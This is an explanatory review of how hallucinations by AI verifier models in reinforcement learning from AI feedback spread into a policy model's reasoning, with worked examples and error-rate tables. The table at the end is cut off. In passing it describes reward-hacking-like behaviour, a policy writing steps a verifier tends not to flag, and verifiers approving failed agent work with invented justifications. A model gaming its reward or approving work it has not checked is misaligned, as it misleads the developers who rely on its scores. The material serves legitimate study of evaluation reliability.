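# How a verifier model's hallucinations spread into a policy's reasoning during reinforcement learning from AI feedback

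## What is a verifier model, and what counts as its hallucination?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second model, instead of a person, judges the work of the language model being trained. The model in training writes several attempts at a problem. The second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers turned to this method because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. But the judge is also a language model, and language models sometimes make false statements. The judge may describe an object that is not in the picture or report an error in a correct step, and the training continues as if it were right. In *Guided Verifier*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) named one result "misguided correction", in which a false correction moves the model in training from correct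 reasoning to incorrect reasoning.

The model being trained is called the **policy**. The word comes from older work on reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that for a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). A **rollout**, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a problem, including any messages from other models along the way. The model that checks the policy's work is the **verifier**, which many papers call a critic or a judge.

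Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles, asked a model which of two responses better fitted a principle, trained another model on those choices, and used its scores as the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) took rewards directly from an off-the-shelf language model, without the intermediate model. AI judges have since come into wider use. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rewards based on rubrics, which extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer.

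### A model in place of an answer key

Much of reinforcement learning for reasoning uses no judging model. Instead, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, or runs the policy's code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey the errors of both these programs and model judges, and call both "verifiers". A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". This is a matching error, not a hallucination, because the program doesn't generate claims about what an image contains or why a step is wrong. Below, "verifier" always means a model.

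Although a program cannot make things up, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to use a model as the verifier in mathematics. First, a policy can reach the right number through bad logic or errors that happen to cancel out, and an answer key will still reward it. Second, a proof often has no final number to check against a key. A model can evaluate the argument itself, with or without a reference solution. Many systems use both, with the key scoring the final answer and the verifier commenting on the steps.

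### What a verifier returns, and when

The simplest verifier returns one score for the whole attempt. Others return a verdict on every step, and some write a critique in ordinary language. Many verifiers combine these formats. Shao and colleagues, for example, trained a verifier that lists the issues it finds in a proof and then assigns a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed).

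These outputs differ greatly in how much they can convey. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries one bit of information per rollout, whereas a critique can locate the error and suggest a repair. This detail makes written feedback useful but also risky. An undeserved zero gives the policy a wrong score, while a mistaken critique can also give it a false fact, such as that a bucket holds six baseballs when it doesn't.

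The timing of a verifier's feedback also affects how far a hallucination can spread within an attempt. In Song and colleagues' set-up, the policy finishes its first attempt, receives the critique, and tries again with both in its context, so the critique cannot influence the first attempt. Sun and colleagues' verifier comments after each step, so an early hallucination can influence every later step of the same attempt.

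### From rewards to an update

Most of the systems discussed below train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or **GRPO**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method takes a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each one against the others. The result is the attempt's **advantage**:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is that attempt's advantage. The mean and standard deviation (std, the typical distance from the mean) use all G rewards. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical.

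Suppose the policy tries a problem four times, and only the first attempt earns a reward:

- The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
- Their mean is 0.25.
- Their standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.433.
- The first attempt's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73.
- Each of the other three has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in four steps: sampling a group of attempts, scoring them, normalising the scores as above, and updating the policy. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

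How well the update can distinguish good steps from bad ones depends on whether rewards come per attempt or per step. With one reward per attempt, every token in the attempt receives the same advantage, so the update makes the sound steps in a failed attempt less likely along with the bad ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each step. In that version, the algorithm normalises the step rewards across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps.

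The formula has no term for whether r_i was deserved. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the training methods it compares treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although nobody can guarantee that it is on very complex tasks.

### Two routes from verifier to policy

A verifier's mistake can reach the policy in two ways.

In the **text route**, the system adds what the verifier writes to the policy's context before the policy writes its next step or attempt. In Song and colleagues' notation, the new prompt is a function of the old prompt, the policy's output and the critique, and that function may simply concatenate them. This route needs no training and operates whenever one model revises its work in response to another.

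In the **reward route**, the verifier affects the policy through the reward r_i. The verifier's verdict sets all or part of the reward, which in turn sets the advantage. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves the second of the four attempts above. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the right one, even though the policy receives none of the verifier's text as input.

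One verifier can use both routes. Bai and colleagues had already used both in separate stages. In the first, a model criticised and revised its own answers, and they trained a model on the revisions. In the second, AI preferences supplied the reward. Sun and colleagues combined the routes in one rollout, where the verifier's comments enter the context and its step verdicts count for a tenth of the reward. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, cites other recent work that combines critiques with numerical rewards during training.

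The verifier's text can influence the policy's parameters even if the verifier assigns no reward, so an accurate reward doesn't make the text route safe. One of Song and colleagues' methods trains the policy to produce, without seeing a critique, the kind of answer it wrote after reading one. Another trains it to predict the critique itself. Their experiments show that both can work well, but with the second method, the policy would presumably learn to write any false critiques it was trained on.

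### Hallucination, false alarm and false pass

A **verifier hallucination** is a statement by the verifier about the image, the facts or the policy's work that the evidence does not support. It can lead to a **false alarm**, in which the verifier reports a fault in a correct step or answer, or a **false pass**, in which it approves an incorrect one.

Sun and colleagues give a visual example of a false alarm and one of a false pass. In the false alarm, the picture shows a circle with centre O, whose diameter CD passes through the midpoint of a chord EF. Angle DCF is 20°, and the task is to find angle EOD. The policy correctly derived that EOD and FOD are both 40°. The verifier rejected the claim that the two angles are equal. Its critique then stated that arcs ED and DF are equal, which implies that the angles are equal, and derived a rule that also gives 40°. In the false pass, the picture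 shows four buckets of baseballs. The policy gave six as the number in each bucket. The verifier confirmed the six, told the policy to multiply by four, and approved the answer of 24, although there are 20 baseballs.

Graph colouring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour, provides an example of a false alarm about facts. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4, now an old model, check proposed colourings. It rejected most of the valid ones, and its written critiques were full of connections that the graph did not contain. One invented connection between two points of the same colour is enough to make a valid colouring appear to break the rule.

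Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a factual false pass. Someone wanted to know what it costs, on average, to build a second storey onto a home. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in any of three runs. When it was shown the passages as well, it flagged the answer.

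The last case stretches the ordinary sense of "hallucination", since the judge's output contained no invented object or rule. It still meets the definition because the output described an answer as free of error without evidence. A narrower definition that required such an invention would leave out many of the approvals that do damage in training.

A verifier can also give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues noticed that a verifier trained only on the accuracy of its scores could receive full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly while "hallucinating non-existent issues". The proof deserved its low score, so the policy's reward contains no error. A policy that read the verifier's critique, however, would try to repair a correct step because of a false alarm.

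Stechly and colleagues found the reverse in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. When given only expressions that equal 24, GPT-4 calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct. In some cases, it calculated the value correctly but still rejected the expression. An evaluation of a verifier should therefore check both whether its verdicts are right and whether the faults it names exist.

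### The trouble with "false positive"

The term "false positive" appears constantly in the papers, with two opposite meanings. Sun and colleagues use it for a valid step that the verifier rejects. Rad and colleagues use it for an incorrect solution that receives a positive reward.

Both uses of "false positive" make sense, depending on the verifier's job. If the job is to detect faults, as a medical test detects disease, a positive result is a reported fault, and a false positive is a reported fault that does not exist. If the job is to grade, a positive result is a pass, and a false positive is a pass that should have been a fail. Work on noisy rewards mostly uses the grading definition, while work on critique and error detection often uses the fault-detection one.

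| Source | Meaning of "false positive" | Plain term |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The verifier rejects a valid step | False alarm |
| Kumar and colleagues | The judge complains about an error-free answer | False alarm |
| Rad and colleagues | An incorrect solution receives a positive reward | False pass |
| Gupta and Joshi | The verifier rewards an incorrect response | False pass |
| Shao and colleagues | A model accepts a flawed proof as valid | False pass |
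| Stechly and colleagues | The verifier accepts a wrong solution | False pass |

The meaning of "false negative" also reverses between papers. Reducing false positives means making the verifier more lenient in one paper and stricter in another. From here on, "false alarm" means rejecting a correct step or answer, and "false pass" means approving a wrong one, whatever terms the source uses.

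## Why do verifiers invent details, and how often?

Model verifiers make mistakes often enough to matter in training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, one language-model verifier approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi attribute these figures to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

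The effect of such rates depends on how often the policy is right. If 50 of 100 attempts are right, this verifier would approve about 42 right answers and 17 wrong ones. If only 20 are right, it would approve about 17 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so most of the approved work would be wrong.

The rates also change with the model under review. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this as a fall as the generator gets stronger, but it compares two different models, not early and late stages of one policy's training. It makes a similar decline during training plausible, but doesn't demonstrate one.

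These figures count wrong verdicts, whatever their cause. Some come from invented details and others from faults that the verifier simply missed.

### Misreading the image

A verifier that misreads a picture checks the policy's work against the wrong facts. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Each of its 1,335 items pairs an original chart, table or graphic with a flawed copy, and the verifier must list the differences. Three commercial models drafted the reference lists of differences, and PhD-level reviewers consolidated them.

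Another language model then compares the verifier's list with the reference list. It labels each reported fault as real, real but misdescribed, or invented, and notes any real faults that the verifier missed. In one item, the original chart gives each region its own colour, but the copy draws every bar in gold. A verifier that reports the lost colours has found a real fault. One that says the bars turned blue has misdescribed that fault, and one that reports a missing bar when all the bars are there has invented a fault.

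The results are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults that the verifier reports. Under strict matching, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 5.3, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29.5, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 40.6. Visual-ERM, which Liu and colleagues trained from the 8-billion-parameter model, scored 42.1, so specialised training improved the score more than the increase in size did.

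An F1 score doesn't show how many faults a verifier invented. A verifier could score 42 by inventing nothing but missing nearly three-quarters of the real faults, or by finding every real fault but inventing nearly three-quarters of what it reports. Misdescribed faults seem to be a small part of the problem, since Visual-ERM's score rises only to 44.7 when partial matches count. Every copy in the benchmark is flawed, so the test doesn't measure how many faults a verifier would report in a perfect copy.

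### Approving what the agent did

When vision-language models judge software agents, their more common error is to approve an agent's behaviour when it has failed. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency **agreement bias**.

They collected about 1,300 attempts by agents at tasks in a web browser or on a desktop computer. The agents succeeded at 47% of the browser tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Each verifier saw the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as approval. They compared these labels with the results of scripts that had direct access to the state of the website or computer.

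Across 14 model configurations, the verifiers recognised 80% to 96% of the successful attempts but only 34% to 78% of the failed ones. GPT-5 did best, and it still approved 22% of the failed attempts.

Common remedies barely helped. In one comparison on browser tasks, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 47%, and taking a majority vote raised it to 48%. Allowing only the labels "success" and "failure" lowered it to 36%. Voting amplifies the more common verdict, and a single verdict on a failed browser task was right only about 48% of the time.

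The verifiers often wrote justifications for their mistaken approvals. In one case, the agent was asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It added the first search result to the cart without sorting by price or checking out, and the verifier judged the task complete. In another, the verifier confirmed an answer that nothing in the agent's attempt supported.

Models make some of these errors even though they can describe useful criteria for judging the task. Andrade and colleagues also asked each model to describe good performance before it saw the attempt, and then to judge the attempt with that description in view. Every model caught more failures this way, with GPT-4.1 Mini improving from 40% to 65%. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may contribute to the errors by teaching models to confuse what is true with what pleases a rater, but they did not test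 this.

### Trusting a coherent account

A verifier may also accept the policy's account of a problem instead of checking it. Some evidence for this comes from mathematics, where Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' wrong solutions tended to be internally consistent. An early mistake, such as a missed case, carried through into a well-organised wrong answer. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to catch. The agreement-bias experiments are not evidence that verifiers accept the policy's account, because the verifiers did not see the agents' own text.

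Model judges sometimes approve responses that only look like reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which judges approved single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:". On average, the false-pass rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. In another study they cite, a policy trained against a step-by-step verifier lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses.

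When a verifier wrongly confirms a claim about an image, it is hard to tell whether the verifier misread the image or repeated the policy's claim without checking. The verifier in Sun and colleagues' example may have done either when it confirmed that there were six baseballs per bucket.

### Judging without the deciding evidence

Without an answer key, a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the policy's. If its own solution is wrong, a correct answer won't match it. For example, a verifier that mistakenly gets 15 may report an error in a policy's correct answer of 12 and give a false reason for the difference.

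Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers in the same study rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' average accuracy on right and wrong solutions levelled off at around 65%, even as they got better at solving problems themselves.

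Missing evidence can also lead to a false pass, as it did for the judge in Kumar and colleagues' building-costs example.

### Looking too hard for faults

Training or prompting a verifier to find faults can lead it to report faults that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that critics that caught more bugs in code also invented more.

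More recent work on mathematical proofs found a similar trade-off and a way to reduce it. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, trained a verifier on proofs that experts had annotated, and tested it as they changed the training data:

| Training data | Invalid proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additions | 72.1% | 33.9% |
| With more annotated proofs, mostly faulty | 79.8% | 43.2% |
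| With about 1,200 correct proofs as well | 77.0% | 18.6% |

The correct proofs were repaired versions of faulty ones. Adding them to the training data more than halved the false alarms with only a small increase in missed errors, so much of the trade-off between the two came from the mix of training examples. The test used only 94 proofs, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little. It also measured rejected proofs instead of invented faults, so it is only indirectly comparable to the OpenAI result.

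Some false alarms exaggerate a real detail of the proof rather than invent an equation or object. Kong and colleagues examined the errors GPT-5.5 made at its highest reasoning setting on a larger set of 888 proofs with expert verdicts. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often pointed to a real but conventional omission, or a harmless choice of notation, and claimed without support that it was a serious error.

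On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when counting only rejections whose explanations agreed with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had incorrect or incomplete explanations. An explanation can be incomplete without containing anything false, so this is not a pure hallucination rate.

Prompts can also discourage verifiers from inventing errors. The verifier prompt in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) allows the model to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer. If a suspected issue is ambiguous, the model must approve the solution "rather than hallucinating an error". This should reduce false alarms, but it may let more wrong solutions through.

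### Sharing the policy's blind spots

A verifier built on the same base model as the policy may share its knowledge gaps, and so miss the mistakes the policy tends to make. The evidence for this cause is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found verification across model families particularly effective. Andrade and colleagues cite work showing that models favour their own writing.

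Agreement bias also appears when the verifier and agent come from different model families. Most of the attempts in Andrade and colleagues' test came from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a verifier, the same model caught 55% of failures across the whole test, while the unrelated Qwen3-235B caught 51% and GPT-4.1 caught 64%. Using a different family also does not guarantee independent errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

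A model may also make different mistakes when writing proofs than it misses when verifying them. In Kong and colleagues' tests, faulty reasoning accounted for 27.7% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, but 66.1% of the invalid proofs it approved. This comparison is only suggestive, because the proofs it judged came from various models and may have contained more reasoning errors than its own.

### Which verifiers reject too much, and which approve too much?

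Verifiers differ widely in the direction of their errors. The rows below come from different tasks, so they are more useful for seeing each verifier's balance of errors than for comparing overall quality. The proof results are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers selected proofs that had produced uncertain verdicts.

| Verifier and task | Right work rejected (false alarms) | Wrong work approved (false passes) | Source |
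|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on mathematics with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting, on advanced proofs | 21.1% | 26.7% | Kong and colleagues |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak judge using science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% | Gupta and Joshi |
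| Claude Opus 4.8 on advanced proofs | 3.6% | 62.1% | Kong and colleagues |

Rule-based answer checkers tend to reject correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that open-source checkers often made matching errors across several mathematical datasets. Test suites for code tend to accept wrong programs, because a program can pass if no test exposes its fault. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes suites that accept the same wrong programs every time.

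Language models acting as judges mostly lean towards passing wrong answers, but AceMath-7B-RM rejected many correct ones. When language models wrote tests for code repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker leans towards false passes or false rejections depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

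A stronger verifier may miss fewer mistakes but raise more false alarms, which can lead to misguided corrections. Kong and colleagues compared 11 models' ability to write and verify proofs for the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Better proof writers caught more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49), though the second correlation is weak evidence with so few models. GPT-5.5 was the best writer on these problems, but as a verifier it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs.

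## How does an invented detail enter the policy's reasoning?

When the verifier's feedback is text, an invented detail enters the policy's prompt with nothing to mark it as false. The Guided Verifier system of Sun and colleagues is a useful example because its verifier comments throughout an attempt and the paper prints several exchanges between the two models.

### One guided rollout

The policy and the verifier both started as copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the verifier on synthetic dialogues in which a guide corrects a solver's errors. They then froze it, so reinforcement learning changed only the policy. For each training problem, the policy made eight attempts, with at most ten verifier turns in each.

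Every attempt repeats the same cycle:

1. The policy reads the image, the question, everything it has written so far and the verifier's latest comment. It then writes the next part of its solution.
2. The verifier reads the image, the question and the policy's steps, including the new one. It does not see its own earlier comments, a separation meant to stop it from approving a step merely because the policy took its advice.
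3. The verifier writes a critique and a score. The score is 0 if it detects a hallucination in the policy's latest message and 1 if it doesn't.
4. The system inserts the critique into the policy's next prompt, in place of the previous one.

The cycle ends when the verifier outputs a stop marker. The probability of a whole chain of reasoning is then

p_guided(y | x) = ∏ π_θ(o_t | x, o_<t, g_<t), multiplied over steps t = 1 to T

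Here x is the image and question, π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, o_t is the policy's step t, and y is the full chain of steps. The earlier steps are o_<t, and the verifier's earlier comments are g_<t. Without a verifier, the formula is the same but omits g_<t. The policy therefore writes every step in y, and the verifier's comments change how likely it is to write each one.

The formula includes all the earlier comments, but the prompt that Sun and colleagues describe contains only the latest one, so a false comment leaves the prompt after one turn. However, if the policy repeats the false claim in a step during that turn, the step stays in the prompt for the rest of the attempt. The verifier also reads that step on its next turn, with no sign that the claim came from its own comment.

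The policy's instructions make an invented detail more likely to enter its reasoning. At test time, they tell the policy to take one small step per turn, end with a question for the verifier, and hold back its final answer until the verifier confirms the solution. They also tell it to use the image, but not what to do when the verifier's output conflicts with the image. The training instructions are looser, allowing three to six short steps per turn, but still require a closing question to the verifier.

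The verifier's instructions put error-checking first and forbid it to solve the problem itself. They also tell it to end an attempt as soon as the policy gives a final answer in the correct format, but this rule does not repeat that the answer must be right.

### What the reward adds

At the end of an attempt, the system computes one reward from three parts:

R = 0.8 · r_acc + 0.1 · r_ver + 0.1 · r_fmt

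- r_acc is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.
- r_ver is 1 − N_fail / T, where N_fail is the number of steps that the verifier scored 0 and T is the total number of steps.
- r_fmt rewards an answer in the required format.

An attempt with four steps, a right answer and correct formatting earns a reward of 1 if the verifier flags none of the steps. If the verifier flags one, r_ver falls to 0.75 and the reward to 0.975. A wrong answer earns 0.2 if the verifier approves every step.

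The verifier's scores can change the reward by at most 0.1, and a false pass cannot earn the 0.8 for correctness. The verifier's comments can lower the reward by more than its scores can. If a false comment leads the policy to a wrong answer, the attempt loses the 0.8, and the resulting update applies to the policy's steps, not to the frozen verifier that made the mistake.

Sun and colleagues argue that the penalty for flagged steps will also make the policy less dependent on the verifier as it improves. They report that their "hallucination" measure fell during training. Since the penalty counts the verifier's flags, a policy could reduce it by reasoning better or by writing steps that this verifier tends not to flag.

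### Why written claims can override an image

The policy has access to the image throughout, so it could in principle notice that a comment is false. Experiments with conflicting text and images help explain why it may not.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave models a question, an image supporting one answer and a passage supporting another. In one example the image showed a blue sky and the passage described a grey one. They blurred the images and scrambled the passages by varying amounts, and found that a simple sum predicted most of the models' preferences:

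s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π_0

The result, s, is the log-odds of choosing the passage's answer over the image's. e_T and e_V measure how far the passage and the image each shift the model's preference when shown alone. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much each source counts when the model has both, and π_0 is the model's preference from the question alone. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences on new examples for three of the four main models, and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3.

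A model can give images more weight than text and still follow the text if the text provides much stronger evidence. On photographs of real-world scenes, the passage gave Qwen3.5-4B evidence 2.88 times as strong as the image did. The model gave text only about two-thirds of the weight it gave images, but the text's contribution was still 1.94 times as large. On scanned documents, where a legible image is very informative, the text's contribution was slightly smaller, at 0.95 times the image's. Barua and colleagues point out that the model can read the answer directly from a passage but has to interpret an image to get it.

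A verifier's comment has the same advantage. "Each bucket holds six" needs no interpretation, while counting the balls does. However, the experiment's passages were not critiques, and the models had no instruction to seek anyone's confirmation. Such an instruction might well increase the text's influence, but the experiment did not test that.

*Words or Vision* (2025) called the tendency to follow contradictory text "blind faith in text". Later results make this tendency look less uniform. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 images that violate common sense, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions correctly from the image alone and 7.9% when the prompt included the false sentence, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the image.

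The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, a much larger relative of the Guided Verifier policy, rose instead, from 56.2% with the image alone to 77.8% with the false sentence, perhaps because even a false sentence directed it to the relevant part of the scene. The wording also mattered a great deal. Vaguer versions of the false sentences raised GPT-5.1's accuracy above its score with no text. GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on a subset of 100 images for which GPT-4o had written new false sentences. It would be unsafe to apply a susceptibility rate from one model and one source of text to another policy and verifier.

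The length of an attempt may also matter. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) examined the attention weights of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which indicate how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next token. As the model's reasoning grew longer, attention shifted from the image towards the reasoning it had already generated. If Guided Verifier's policy behaves similarly, a false claim it adopts early will be harder to correct from the image later. However, attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model relies on.

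### The baseballs: a false pass under another name

Sun and colleagues describe two ways their system fails, of which "misguided correction" is the more serious. They say the verifier hallucinates something that is not in the image and issues "toxic guidance", which forces a policy that might have been reasoning correctly onto a wrong path. Their example is the four buckets of baseballs.

The printed exchange does not fit that account very well. The policy first wrote that there were four buckets with the same number of balls in each, followed by a question about how many were in one. The verifier scored this 0 because it contained no count, and wrote back that the policy should find the number from the image and multiply by four, without suggesting a number. The policy then wrote that each bucket held six. The verifier confirmed this with a score of 1, then approved the wrong total of 24.

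The policy produced the wrong number, and the verifier confirmed it. This false pass removed the last obvious chance to recount, though it didn't lead the policy away from correct reasoning. We don't know whether the policy would have recounted without it, because the paper doesn't show the policy attempting this problem alone.

The scores were also nearly the reverse of what they should have been. The verifier marked only the opening message as a hallucination, although that message invented nothing and followed the instruction to begin with a clarifying question. The verifier passed both messages that depended on the false count. If this had been a training attempt, its reward would have been 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.1, or about 0.17, kept low by the answer key and not by the verifier.

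False passes like this one can be very persistent. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. When the researchers fed the verdicts and explanations back to the answering model over five turns, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

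Jin and colleagues also had every model judge its own and the others' wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. This strengthens the mixed evidence above for shared blind spots, and it is relevant to Guided Verifier, whose two models started as the same model.

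When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. In the baseball case, a verifier from the same base model might therefore have misread the picture itself and counted six, even without seeing the policy's count. Medical images are a harder test than general images, however, with false-pass rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher in the same paper.

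### A rule that the verifier made up

Another exchange in the Guided Verifier paper comes closer to misguided correction, although Sun and colleagues include it to make a different point. It is from a test that used earlier versions of the policy as the verifier. In this exchange, the verifier was the base model before any training, and the solver, according to the paper, was the fully trained policy.

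The problem is to find angle BDC, given a circle in which angle BEC is 110°. The options are 35°, 45°, 55° and 70°, and the answer key gives 35°. A familiar theorem seems to apply, which says that an angle at the edge of a circle is half the angle at the centre on the same arc. The solver considered it and correctly noted that E was not necessarily the centre.

The verifier scored this 0 and told the solver it was overcomplicating the problem. It proposed that an angle at the edge of the circle is half of any angle inside it that faces the same arc, and suggested checking whether half of 110 matched an option. The solver called this a good point, supposed that the figure might be symmetric, and got 55°. The verifier approved the reasoning because 55° was among the choices, and the attempt ended with the wrong answer.

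The proposed rule is false in general. If the chords AC and BD cross at E, as the solver describes them in other attempts at this problem, then

- angle BEC = ½ (arc BC + arc AD), and
- angle BDC = ½ arc BC.

Arcs BC and AD must add up to 220°. Angle BDC is half of angle BEC only when the two arcs are equal, as they are when E is the centre. The keyed answer of 35° makes arc BC 70° and arc AD 150°, so the rule does not apply.

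In this exchange, the false statement did start with the verifier, and the policy gave up a sound objection to accept it. But the policy had not found the 35° answer or a method that would lead to it, so the example shows it losing a correct doubt after a false comment, which is slightly less than losing a correct solution.

With the trained verifier, the system got the same problem right, but through unsound reasoning. The solver began by inventing a theorem that happened to give 35°. The verifier's critique called the theorem hallucinated, but its score of 1 meant it had detected no hallucination, so the text route and the reward route carried opposite verdicts on the same step. The verifier then advised the solver to judge by eye whether 35° or 55° looked more plausible. The solver tested the options and kept 35°, which would get full marks for correctness against an answer key.

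The solver can also influence the verifier. When a late version of the policy served as the verifier, the solver assumed that the two arcs were equal and answered 55°. The verifier twice flagged the assumption as unjustified. The solver repeated it almost unchanged, and the verifier then accepted it as appropriate in context. The only new thing in the verifier's prompt by then was the solver's repetition of the assumption.

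### False alarms with and without damage

The second failure that Sun and colleagues describe is a loss of efficiency. Their example is the angle EOD problem described earlier, in which the verifier rejected the claim that two equal angles were equal. They attribute this to rigidity, meaning that the verifier accepted only its own method when another was equally valid. But the verifier also made a factual error by rejecting a true statement.

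The policy wrote that the correction was right and redid the problem the verifier's way. It still reached the right answer, 40°, because the verifier's approach happened to lead there too. The exchange suggests that the policy completely accepted the verifier's false objection, so a critique with the same objection but a bad alternative might have produced a wrong answer.

Unlike the baseball example, a case involving a software agent meets every part of the definition of misguided correction. Andrade and colleagues, whose work on agreement bias appears above, also had a verifier comment on an agent's work while it carried out tasks on websites. In one task, the user's request could be satisfied with either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent completed it correctly. The verifier's feedback then added a requirement that the user had not given, which was to find the cheapest option across both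 states. The agent followed the feedback, and its correct result became a wrong one.

Good corrections enter the policy's reasoning in the same way. In a calculus problem from the Guided Verifier paper, the policy had to choose the integral for the area between two curves. It used 2 as the upper limit because the graph had a label at (2, 0). The verifier generated a comment that this was where one curve met the horizontal axis, not where the two curves met, with an instruction to set the two equations equal. The curves meet at 0, 1.5 and 4, so the limit should be 1.5, and the policy changed its answer to the right option. Andrade and colleagues report a similar case in which an agent had not sorted its search results and did so after a comment from the verifier.

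These comments take the same form as the harmful ones, naming a fault, giving a reason and proposing a next step. A policy that ignored every comment of this form would have avoided misguided corrections but also kept the wrong integral.

### What the verifier did to the scores

Individual exchanges can show how a false claim spreads but not how often. Sun and colleagues measured overall accuracy on three benchmarks, with these results for the 8-billion-parameter models:

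| Set-up | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MathVista algebra | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy alone | 46.83 | 67.31 | 64.06 | 62.44 |
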